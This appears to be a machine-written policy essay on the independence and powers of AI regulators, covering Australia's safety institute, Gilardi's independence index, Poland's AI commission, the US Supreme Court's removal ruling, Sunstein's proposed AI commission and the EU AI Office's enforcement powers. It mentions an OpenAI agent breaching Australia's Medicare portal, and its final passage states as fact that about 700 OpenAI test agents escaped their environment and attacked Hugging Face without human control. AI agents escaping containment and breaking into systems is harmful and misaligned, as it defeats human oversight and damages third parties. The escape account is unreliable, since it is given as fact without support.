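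The institute that tests models will stay in the industry department. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton, the ministers who founded it, also spoke of attracting investment and raising productivity. The institute works with frontier developers under voluntary agreements, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science*. The department's conflict of mandates could therefore affect even a regulator that is formally outside it. Suppose the institute found a dangerous fault in an OpenAI model. OpenAI is helping to build a large data centre near Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), and the industry department would want that project to go ahead. If the department delayed the institute's findings or toned them down, the regulator might never learn that it had a reason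 to act. The law could reduce this danger by letting the regulator commission its own tests and requiring the institute to send it every result.

Housing the regulator in the prime minister's department would not remove the conflict either. A prime minister has more to consider than an industry minister, including the votes of people who distrust AI, but also wants the economy to grow. MLex's *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026) reports that Albanese told business leaders in August that he wanted to attract investment in frontier AI and large data centres.

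### The case for keeping them together

Expertise is a good argument for housing a regulator in a ministry that promotes the industry. A ministry that funds research and negotiates with developers meets their engineers and hears of new products early, while a new regulator has to build these contacts from nothing. The Australian government makes a related argument for promoting the industry. It believes the authorities will have more "access and influence" over companies that train their models in Australia. An expensive data centre in the country would make a developer more reluctant to leave, but it would also make the government more reluctant to let the developer go.

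Japan's experience weakens the argument from expertise. The safety agency had the industry ministry's contacts for a decade but still understood the reactors less well than TEPCO did, partly because officials changed posts too often to become specialists. The ministry's close ties to the companies gave it mostly the information they chose to share.

A host ministry also gives the regulator a minister who can speak for it in cabinet. Australia's documents show how useful this can be. For a week after OpenAI's email, the matter stayed among technical staff and the signals intelligence agency. Once officials briefed the office of Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Medicare, her team informed the prime minister's office and five other ministers' offices within two days. An independent regulator may have nobody to do this for it. Born, for example, had no ally of Rubin's standing. However,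 a minister decides which of the regulator's concerns to pass on. Gallagher had good reason to raise a breach by a foreign company, but an industry minister might be slower to report a fault in a product that his own department had paid for.

The third argument is that companies and foreign governments should hear a single policy. If an industry ministry invites a developer to build a model and a regulator then forbids its release, the developer has wasted its money and will be wary of the next invitation. A single ministry can decide before anyone invests. But it can also decide in private, so that voters never learn what risk it accepted on their behalf. In the Tsuruga case, the public could see that the regulator had refused and why, and a government that wanted the reactor running would have had to change the law openly.

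A regulator can have most of these advantages without being controlled by the promoting ministry. It can hire engineers from industry, a minister from another department can present the regulator's views in cabinet, and the law can require the two sides to consult before a company invests. Protecting a regulator that stays inside the ministry is harder, because the ministry can influence it through ordinary decisions about staff promotions and priorities that no outsider would notice.

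## Appointment, dismissal and budget: what independence changes

Moving a regulator out of a ministry that promotes the industry removes one source of pressure on the regulator. Pressure can also come from whoever appoints its head, whoever can dismiss her and whoever pays its staff. A legislature can limit each of these powers separately, so a regulator may be well protected against one and exposed to another.

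### The parts of formal independence

A minister who has sole power to appoint a regulator's head can pick someone who already agrees with him, and will then have little need to give instructions. So lawmakers often require a second body's consent. At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, the president nominates the five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party.

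A long term lets the head of a regulator outlast the government that appointed her. FTC commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, so a president who dismissed nobody would fill about three of the five seats in a four-year term. He would eventually get his majority, but until then he would have to work with his predecessor's choices.

This protection is weaker when an official can seek a second term, as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) was doing during his dispute with the European Commission. The president of the European Central Bank cannot seek one because the law limits her to a single eight-year term, though she may still want a good job afterwards.

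Dismissal rules usually either let the appointing authority remove the head at any time or require a cause, such as misconduct or incapacity, but not disagreement over policy. Requiring a cause protects the head only if a court can enforce the rule in time, and a government can sometimes avoid it by abolishing the post. Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority in January 2012, ending the commissioner's six-year term more than two years early. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that this had broken EU law, but by then his original term had only months left and his successor was established in the post.

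Politicians can punish a regulator less visibly through its budget. Industry fees reduce its dependence on the treasury, though not always by much. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it licenses, but Congress still decides how much it may spend.

The law can forbid ministers to give the regulator instructions, but this protection is weak if the minister can dismiss a head of the regulator who refuses to follow them. In February 2025, President Trump ordered independent agencies to send major draft rules to the White House for review and to follow his and the attorney general's interpretation of the law. A commissioner who was sure of keeping her post could have contested the order more easily.

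### How Gilardi's index works

In 2002 Fabrizio Gilardi, a political scientist, published an index that turns such rules into a score from 0 (no formal independence) to 1 (complete formal independence). He adapted it from a measure of central bank independence. The index has about twenty questions, and each possible answer has a fixed value. For example:

- **Who appoints the head?** One or two ministers score 0, the cabinet as a whole 0.25, the legislature 0.5, and the executive and legislature together 0.75. The agency's own board scores 1.
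- **How long is the term?** Four years score 0.4, five years 0.6, six to eight years 0.8 and anything longer 1.
- **When can the appointing authority dismiss the head?** At its discretion scores 0. A law that is silent on the matter scores 0.33, one that allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy 0.67, and one that rules out dismissal altogether 1.

The questions fall into five groups: the head, the other board members, relations with government and parliament, finances and organisation, and regulatory powers. Gilardi averages the answers within each group and then averages the five group scores.

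The table below applies six of Gilardi's questions to the EDPS and to the FTC as Congress designed it. It is a simplified illustration, not a score he calculated.

| Question | EDPS | Score | FTC, under its statute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | Parliament and member states, from a Commission shortlist | 0.75 | President, with the Senate's consent | 0.75 |
| Length of term | Five years | 0.60 | Seven years | 0.80 |
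| Grounds for dismissal | Serious misconduct or no longer meeting the conditions of the post | 0.67 | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | 0.67 |
| Source of budget | Public money | 0.00 | Public money and fees | 0.50 |
| Who controls staff? | The EDPS | 1.00 | The FTC | 1.00 |
| Who, other than a court, can overturn decisions? | Nobody | 1.00 | Nobody | 1.00 |
| **Total** | | **4.02** | | **4.72** |

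Dividing each total by six gives 0.67 for the EDPS and 0.79 for the FTC. Most of the gap comes from the budget question. The EDPS has its own heading in the EU budget, which stops the Commission from simply moving its money elsewhere, but the index doesn't count this protection.

An average also treats the protections as if one could make up for another. A regulator could have a high average because of its budget and its control of staff, even though a president can dismiss its head at any time.

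Gilardi later scored the formal independence of regulators in 17 European countries and seven sectors. Those that oversee markets, such as telecoms and finance, generally scored higher than those responsible for food safety, medicines or the environment. One explanation is that governments want private investment in telephone networks and power stations, but investors fear that a minister will cut prices once the infrastructure is built. An independent regulator reassures them. AI developers may see less benefit in a safety regulator that ministers cannot influence, so an AI safety regulator may lack the commercial support that helped telecoms regulators win independence.

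### Does independence in law produce independence in practice?

In *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007), Martino Maggetti examined whether agencies with more formal independence were also more independent in practice. He rated 16 European agencies that supervised finance, competition or telecoms on both kinds of independence. To measure actual independence, he relied mainly on a questionnaire about matters such as how often agency staff met politicians and companies, who influenced the budget and whether people moved between the agency and the industry.

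Maggetti concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Politicians largely left alone some agencies with modest legal protection, but not others with strong protection. Agencies tended to be freer from politicians if they were older, if many political actors had to agree before the law could change, and if they belonged to networks of similar regulators abroad. The study covered 16 agencies, so a few misjudged answers could change the pattern.

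Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop reached a more favourable conclusion in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), finding that agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice. Their statistical analysis covered a larger set of agencies from several countries and measured this independence by how vulnerable the agencies' heads were to political change. If heads tend to leave soon after a new government takes office, politicians are probably replacing them.

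The two results are compatible, because legal independence can make independence in practice more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it. Hanretty and Koop's measure has its own weakness, however, because an agency head who does whatever each minister wants may keep her job for years and look independent. Countries whose politicians respect regulators may also write stronger laws, in which case the effect of the politicians' habits would be wrongly attributed to the law.

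Research on central banks suggests that the wider legal system matters too, because the text of a law is a poor guide to a bank's actual independence where governments ignore it. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared central banks in 72 countries. In industrial countries, greater legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries it did not, but how often governments replaced the bank's governor helped to explain inflation.

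Stronger legal protection can also make politicians care more about whom they appoint, because a minister who cannot instruct a regulator later has a good reason to choose an ally. In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016), Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik examined 700 senior appointments at more than 100 agencies in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job when the agency had more formal independence.

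These studies measure who controls a regulator, not how well it does its job. In 2018, Koop and Hanretty used expert ratings to compare the quality of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries. Authorities with more formal independence received better ratings, while rules that made them more accountable to politicians had no clear effect. Competition law is a mature field, and experts agree much more about what good work looks like there than they do in AI safety.

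### How Poland's commission lost its own staff

Poland's new AI commission illustrates the limits of formal independence. Poland missed the EU's August 2025 deadline for setting up its authority, Rzeczpospolita reports, and the government was still arguing about how to design it a month later.

*Building a centralised national AI authority* (Króliński, 2026) describes the Polish digital ministry's September 2025 proposal for a commission with its own bureau, funded directly from the state budget. The bureau would have 100 staff by 2027, and the whole arrangement would cost about 448 million złoty over ten years. The ministry pointed out that the AI Act requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias", and argued that Poland had too few AI specialists for several regulators to compete over them.

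The finance ministry replied that the AI Act did not require a new agency. It first suggested a unit inside the digital ministry and then, in November, placing the commission within the telecoms regulator. The second option might have protected the commission better than the eventual compromise, because the telecoms regulator already had some legal independence from ministers, but it would also have tied the commission to one industry's regulator.

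On 18 November the digital ministry submitted two versions of the bill to a cabinet committee. One kept the separate bureau, and the other, which the government chose, put the commission's staff in the digital ministry. The projected cost fell by 38 per cent, to about 278 million złoty over ten years, and the planned staff fell to 70. The money would now come from the ministry's budget.

The drafters tried to protect the commission's staff from the ministry that employed them. Under the bill, the commission's members and these employees would be independent in their supervisory work. A draft of January 2026 also gave the commission's chair sole authority over the unit's staff. The draft of 23 February returned that authority to the ministry's director general, who was only required to cooperate with the chair. An inspector could therefore take instructions on a case from the chair while depending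 on the ministry for promotion.

This late change looks small on Gilardi's scale. If control of staff moves from the commission to both bodies jointly, the score for that question drops from 1 to 0.5, which lowers the average of the six questions used above by only 0.08. The score for the budget question stays the same because the funding was public in both versions.

The Sejm has since passed the law, voting 421 to 3 with 18 abstentions on 11 June 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Obywatele będą mogli skarżyć łamanie przepisów o AI. Sejm przyjął ustawę* (2026). RMF24's *Co dalej z AI w Polsce?* describes the amendments as mostly editorial, though one set a firm deadline for the Senate to vote on the chair's appointment. The digital minister's office remains responsible for supporting the commission. The same minister may also fund AI research and development, so the commission's staff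 work in a ministry that can pay for projects they may later have to inspect.

President Karol Nawrocki signed the act in July, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026). The Dziennik Ustaw, Poland's official journal, published it on 27 July, and it took effect on 11 August.

### Choosing the first chair

*Kto pokieruje komisją ds. sztucznej inteligencji?* (Łozińska, 2026) reports that the Sejm's speaker or any group of 35 deputies may nominate the chair. Opposition parties with enough seats can therefore put forward a candidate. None succeeded in doing so for the first appointment, and Krzypkowska, the digital ministry official, remained the only candidate.

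Civil society groups had pressed for and got a public hearing, according to OKO.press' *Państwowa Komisja ds. AI*. It took place in the Senate on 15 September. Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* reports that the groups asked Krzypkowska about the commission's independence. She presented the commission mainly as a body that would help companies use AI safely rather than seek to punish them. But she also said her first inspections would target banned systems that assess employees' emotions, and tools that create sexual images of children or undress people in photographs.

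Three days later the Sejm appointed her by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions, as Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026) reports. Deputies were much less united on the chair than on the law. This fits Ennser-Jedenastik's argument that politicians care who runs an independent body, though abstaining is a mild objection. She took office in late September for five years, according to TVN24's *Od dzisiaj można składać skargi na AI*.

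Her term should outlast the current parliament, and she does not owe her post to the digital minister alone. But neither fact gives her control over the people who will carry out her inspections. *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026) mainly questions whether legal guarantees of independence can make up for this administrative dependence.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question in a 2012 case about Austria's data protection commission. Austrian law freed the commission's members from instructions, but the commission's office was part of the Federal Chancellery and its staff were Chancellery officials. The court held that freedom from instructions was not enough to make the commission independent, because the staff's superiors could still influence them. It did not require a separate budget.

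That ruling does not settle the Polish case, because the AI Act's wording is weaker than the "complete independence" that EU data protection law demands. The arrangements also differ in practice, since Poland's act extends independence to the ministry employees who do the commission's work. But the Austrian case is still a guide to what to watch for in Warsaw, namely whether staff who pursue a case the ministry dislikes still get promoted, and whether the ministry fills vacancies in the unit as quickly as it fills its own.

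### The US removal ruling

In the United States, the main dispute concerns dismissal. For 90 years, Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that let it protect members of certain commissions from dismissal without cause. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed an FTC commissioner without citing any of the causes listed in the statute. The court ruled against him, reasoning that the FTC's work was closer to a court's or a legislature's than to the executive's.

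Trump tested the limits of this decision in March 2025, when he dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued to get her post back.

In June 2025 the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by email and without giving a cause. His term ran until 2029, and the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Three weeks earlier, Trump had ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. No public evidence connects Hanson's dismissal to a particular safety decision, but his colleagues could conclude that they too might be dismissed without cause.

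The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) settled the FTC dispute on 29 June by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Constitution gives all executive power to the president.
2. He cannot exercise it alone, so others must exercise part of it for him.
3. He is responsible to voters for what they do, and must therefore be able to remove them.
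4. The FTC makes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court, which is executive work.
5. Congress therefore may not restrict the president's power to dismiss its members.

The ruling overturned whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. The majority left open whether Congress may protect officials who do not exercise executive power from dismissal, and mentioned the Federal Reserve as a possible example. In a separate, narrow decision, the court found that the administration had not let a Federal Reserve board member argue her case before dismissing her, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

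The ruling affects much more than the FTC. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump has also dismissed Democratic members of agencies that deal with job discrimination and unsafe products. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues licences, makes rules and imposes fines, so the court's reasoning very probably applies to it too.

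Under the simplified score above, the FTC's score for dismissal now drops from 0.67 to 0. Its total falls to 4.05 and its average to 0.68, still slightly higher than the EDPS's 0.67. The index therefore rates the two almost equally, even though only the Court of Justice can remove the EDPS and an FTC commissioner can be dismissed by email. That makes it not much use for judging how either would behave in a dispute with the government.

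Congress can still create commissions with several members, require the Senate's consent to appointments and make a commission publish the reasons for its decisions. With these rules, a president needs more time to change a regulator's decisions and does so more visibly, but he can still dismiss a member whose vote he dislikes.

### Sunstein's AI commission

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under Barack Obama, started from the ruling when he proposed an AI regulator in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026), published on 11 September. He calls his notes preliminary and tentative. He would give the regulator five members and a chair rather than a single head, because a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives.

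The commission would have the power to investigate AI companies, require regular reports from them, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts could review its penalties and rules, and probably its emergency orders. Sunstein leaves open whether the commission should license AI companies and whether those companies should fund it.

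He sees a good argument for making it independent to reduce political pressure, but thinks Congress probably no longer has the authority to do so. He suggests that the president could instead publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. He says the promise would be unenforceable but thinks it could still be important.

The value of a president's promise not to dismiss an AI commissioner would depend on the consequences of breaking it. A president who dismisses a central banker risks a fall in the bond market within hours. Dismissing an AI commissioner who was delaying a popular model might well raise AI companies' share prices. People worried about AI safety would object most, but a president who wanted the model released would probably have already accepted their anger. The commissioner's term may also run into the next presidency, and the promise would not bind the new president.

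Recent experience with weaker protections is discouraging. US law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and abuse inside a department. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. A federal judge ruled in September that this was unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors who had sued. Under the same president, a voluntary promise seems unlikely to protect officials better than this law did, though another president might feel more bound by it.

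The commission could still do useful work without independence. Most of Sunstein's powers apply to companies, and the commission's fines and demands for documents would still bind developers even if the president could dismiss its members. It would be weak when the president and the developer wanted the same thing.

### Independence and democratic control

Some people welcome that limit. Blocking a powerful AI model may prevent a disaster, but it may also slow economic growth or weaken the country's position against a rival, and weighing these outcomes is a political judgment. Voters who dislike the result can remove a president or a minister, but not a commissioner. If the president can't remove her either, nobody they elected is responsible for her decision. James Madison made this argument in 1789, and it is central to Roberts's opinion.

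Germany made a similar argument before the EU's Court of Justice when it defended state governments' control over data protection authorities. The court rejected the argument in 2010, replying that parliament can appoint a regulator's leaders, define its powers in law and require it to report, while judges can review what it does. On this view, a regulator is accountable for following the law elected representatives wrote, even if no minister can tell it how to decide a particular case.

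This reply is persuasive where the law is clear, but less so for AI safety, where a statute may require only that the regulator prevent "unacceptable" risks and leave it to decide what those are. The more discretion the regulator has, the more it is making policy, and the more reason voters have to want a say.

Roberts also argued that independence from the president often means dependence on Congress. Brooksley Born's defeat over derivatives supports him, since Congress stopped her. But Congress had to pass a law to do so, and everyone could see who had voted for it. A president who can dismiss commissioners can often get his way without any public decision, because a commissioner who expects to lose her job over a rule may soften it herself.

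A government can keep the power to overrule a regulator without controlling its daily work. In Germany, the economics minister may approve a merger that the competition authority has prohibited if he finds that the public interest outweighs the harm. Sigmar Gabriel did this in 2016 for a takeover between two supermarket chains, citing the employees' jobs. The chair of the government's advisory commission on monopolies resigned in protest, and a court suspended the approval, partly because of Gabriel's private talks with the parties. Gabriel could overrule the regulator, but he had to do so in his own name, give reasons and defend them in court. An AI law could give a minister the same power to overrule a regulator's decision to block a model.

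Another objection to independence is that the regulator has no ally in the cabinet, a problem Born also faced. This disadvantage is clearest when the cabinet divides up money, because the finance ministry has good reason to look for savings in a body that no minister defends. But the minister who supported Poland's commission asked for a separate bureau with 100 staff and did not get it. A friendly minister may also want something in return. The Polish compromise saved public money and left the digital ministry in charge of the commission's staff.

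Lawmakers can partly replace the missing ally. The US derivatives regulator must send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, so legislators can see what it asked for before the president's officials cut it. Poland's commission includes the heads of the competition and telecoms authorities, who have standing of their own and may speak up for it. Sunstein suggests requiring his commission to consult the secretaries of defense and state in certain cases. This would give it regular access to powerful departments, but also give those departments an early chance to object.

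## Powers to demand information, inspect, order and fine: the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has little formal independence because it is part of a European Commission department, but it has considerable legal powers over frontier developers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, working through the office, has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes, take a model off the EU market and fine the provider. These powers come from Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 of the EU AI Act.

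### Who can start a case

Article 88, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. A national authority such as Poland's commission can ask the Commission to act if it needs help with its own cases, but it can't fine OpenAI over a model. A developer therefore can't look for a lenient regulator among 27 countries, but if the Commission chooses not to act against a company, no other regulator can enforce the rules in its place.

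Under Article 89, the office monitors whether providers comply, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to it. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, considers downstream companies well placed to notice a breach because they receive technical documentation that the public does not. However, they also depend on the developer for their product, which gives them a reason not to complain.

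The office also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*). The Future of Life Institute explains that an alert needs a simple majority of the panel, and that the office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

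All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though those that release a model as open source are exempt from most of the documentation requirements. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

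### Requests for information

The European Commission normally begins a case by asking the provider for information. Under *Article 91*, in the Commission's online edition of the act, it may request the documentation the provider must already keep and any other information needed to assess whether the provider complies. It does not need to suspect a breach first. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. The provider must then supply the information. Its lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

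A company can object that a question has nothing to do with compliance. It can probably also refuse to answer questions that would make it admit a breach. The Court of Justice has recognised that limit in competition cases since 1989, while still requiring companies to hand over facts and documents.

The AI Act does not set a deadline for a company's reply, so the Commission sets one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the procedural rules, which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under these rules, a company can ask for an extension before the deadline if it gives reasons, and the Commission must consider whether the extra time would harm its investigation. A case can still stall if a company keeps asking for extensions or sends thousands of pages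 that answer very little.

A request for information also yields only what the company knows. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record its agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal, and until then even an honest answer to a question about incidents would have omitted the breach.

### Structured dialogue

The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests information, asks for access to a model or orders a measure. The office can use the dialogue to learn how the company tests a model and what safeguards it has, and the company can correct misunderstandings before they lead to accusations. The dialogue is optional for the office and does not itself produce an order, so the company has nothing to challenge in court.

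Since 2025, the office has held less formal talks called "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes them as a "first tool of choice" and says the Commission may use its formal powers where they are not sufficient. This is a reasonable way to deal with a company that wants to comply, and it saves the office work. But the AI Act sets no time limit for either kind of talks, so a company that wants to delay has good reason to prolong them. Christoph warns that if the first structured dialogues produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the office does not want a confrontation.

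Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models can expect gentler treatment. The code is voluntary and sets out ways to meet the act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral are among those that signed. The Commission has promised signatories "increased trust" and will mainly check whether they follow the code. Companies that did not sign, most prominently Meta, can expect more questions and more detailed ones.

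### Testing the model

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the office can test a model to assess compliance when the information the provider supplied is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't need the Board's consent.

The procedural rules define access broadly. The Commission can require access through an API (the software interface that customers use), to the source code, to the servers that run the model, and to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training that determine its behaviour). Evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while they use it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what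 the evaluators do, so that the company can't learn the test questions and train its model to pass them.

The Commission must request access through a formal decision that specifies the technical means and a deadline. A company can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, for instance by arguing that the evaluators could answer their question without the weights. It can also object to an outside expert the Commission appoints. The Commission must consider whether the expert has had contracts with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months, which rules out many of the people who know these models best or complicates their appointment. Disputes over who will do an evaluation could therefore delay it before testing begins.

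Officials can examine a developer's model as thoroughly as an employee could, but Articles 91 to 93 do not let them enter the developer's offices or question its engineers. They depend on the company for its internal emails and incident records.

### Orders and binding commitments

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. It may also request that the provider reduce a systemic risk, or that it restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although the article calls these requests, a provider that fails to comply can be fined.

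These orders have different conditions. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". It cannot avoid this step by ordering the provider to comply with the act, because that power does not cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most powerful models. Restricting or withdrawing a model is subject only to the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". On the wording alone, the Commission could therefore take a model off the market without evaluating it, but could not order a safeguard without an evaluation. A court would probably ask why a milder measure would not have been enough.

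Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks (activeMind.legal, *Article 94*). The authority must state its exact reasons and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. The company can then go to court, where a judge can suspend the order while the case continues. Amazon obtained such a suspension in September 2023 for one of its duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but a higher judge reversed it six months later.

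In an emergency, the Commission can impose interim measures before it completes a full investigation. The procedural rules allow this if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, and if the provider appears at first sight to have broken the act. Such measures could include stopping a company from releasing a model. But Articles 88 to 94 do not mention interim measures, and the Commission wrote the procedural rules itself under clauses on evaluations and fines. A company might argue that the Commission has given itself a power that legislators did not grant, though the Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model.

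A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it makes them binding and declares that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with competition law, where companies often change their conduct without the Commission finding that they broke the rules. A settlement is quicker than litigation and gives the company a say in the remedy. But nobody learns whether the original conduct was legal, so other developers get less guidance. If the company breaks its commitments, or gave false information to get them accepted, the Commission can reopen proceedings that may end in a fine.

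### The fine

The Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules on general-purpose models, ignores or falsely answers a request for information, disobeys an order under Article 93 or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum in the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

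maximum fine = max(3% × worldwide turnover, €15 million)

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million can be fined up to €15 million, which is 15 per cent of its turnover.

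Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing to provide information or access to a model. Article 101 contains no such tier and sets the same maximum for both refusals as for other breaches. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* attributes the smaller figures to Article 99(5), which concerns false information given to national authorities or to the bodies that certify AI products.

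The maximum fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover equals about 11 days' revenue. For a fast-growing developer, it is a smaller share of current revenue because the calculation uses the previous year's turnover. If turnover has since tripled from €20 billion to €60 billion, the maximum fine of €600 million is 1 per cent of current turnover. An order to withdraw a model may therefore be the greater threat. If the order stopped all EU sales for a developer that earns a fifth of its €20 billion turnover there, the developer would lose €600 million in sales in about 55 days.

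Article 101 also refers to "periodic penalty payments", which grow for as long as a company refuses to comply, much like the daily fines that China's environmental regulators can impose. But the article mentions them only in the passage on how to set the amount, and it grants only a power to fine. A company facing such payments would have a good argument that they lack a legal basis.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and, if asked, give it access to the file. The company's outside lawyers and experts can usually read confidential documents that its own staff can't. The company gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

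The Commission has five years from a breach, or from the end of a continuing one, to impose a fine. Each new investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten, and time spent in court does not count. A developer can delay a fine for years but would find it hard to escape one by waiting.

### Authority over companies' own AI systems

The office's main powers were originally over models, while national authorities supervised most of the products built on them. The July 2026 amendments gave it exclusive authority over AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The office also gained authority over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

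The office has investigative powers over these systems that it lacks over models. Under a new Article 75a, officials can inspect a provider's premises and interview people about the subject of the investigation, according to Mondaq. An inspector could therefore visit a developer to examine its chatbot, but would have no right to do so if the case concerned only the model inside it. The same engineers may work on both, so companies and the Commission may well argue about which one an inspection concerns.

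The new authority covers fewer duties for now, because the same amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems. But it could already matter for a tool such as Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images, possibly including images of children, appeared on the platform. Since 2 December, the AI Act has banned systems that generate such material, so the office has a more direct legal basis for a similar case.

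### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them.

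Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first covered the safety and security of models, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

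The missing summaries were easy to start with because anyone can check whether a company has published one. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries on 7 August and estimated that another 20 models should have had one. The safety questions are harder to follow up because the office has to judge whether a company's tests and safeguards are good enough.

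The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In other EU laws, a simple request is weaker than a formal decision. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine a platform for a false answer to either, but it can fine a platform for not answering only if it requested the information by decision. Mondaq describes a similar distinction in the AI Act for the systems under the office's new authority. A provider need not answer a simple request about a system, but it risks a fine if its answer is incorrect or misleading.

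Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. Providers must supply the information whether or not the Commission has adopted a decision, and Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3 per cent or €15 million both for ignoring a request and for giving a false or incomplete answer. The recipients of the August requests were therefore legally obliged to reply, even though the requests were called "simple". A company that ignored one could have argued that the title misled it, which might have reduced a fine. That is a weak defence for a company with lawyers, particularly as a request must mention the possible fines.

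### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on two OpenAI models and coordinated the attack without human control.

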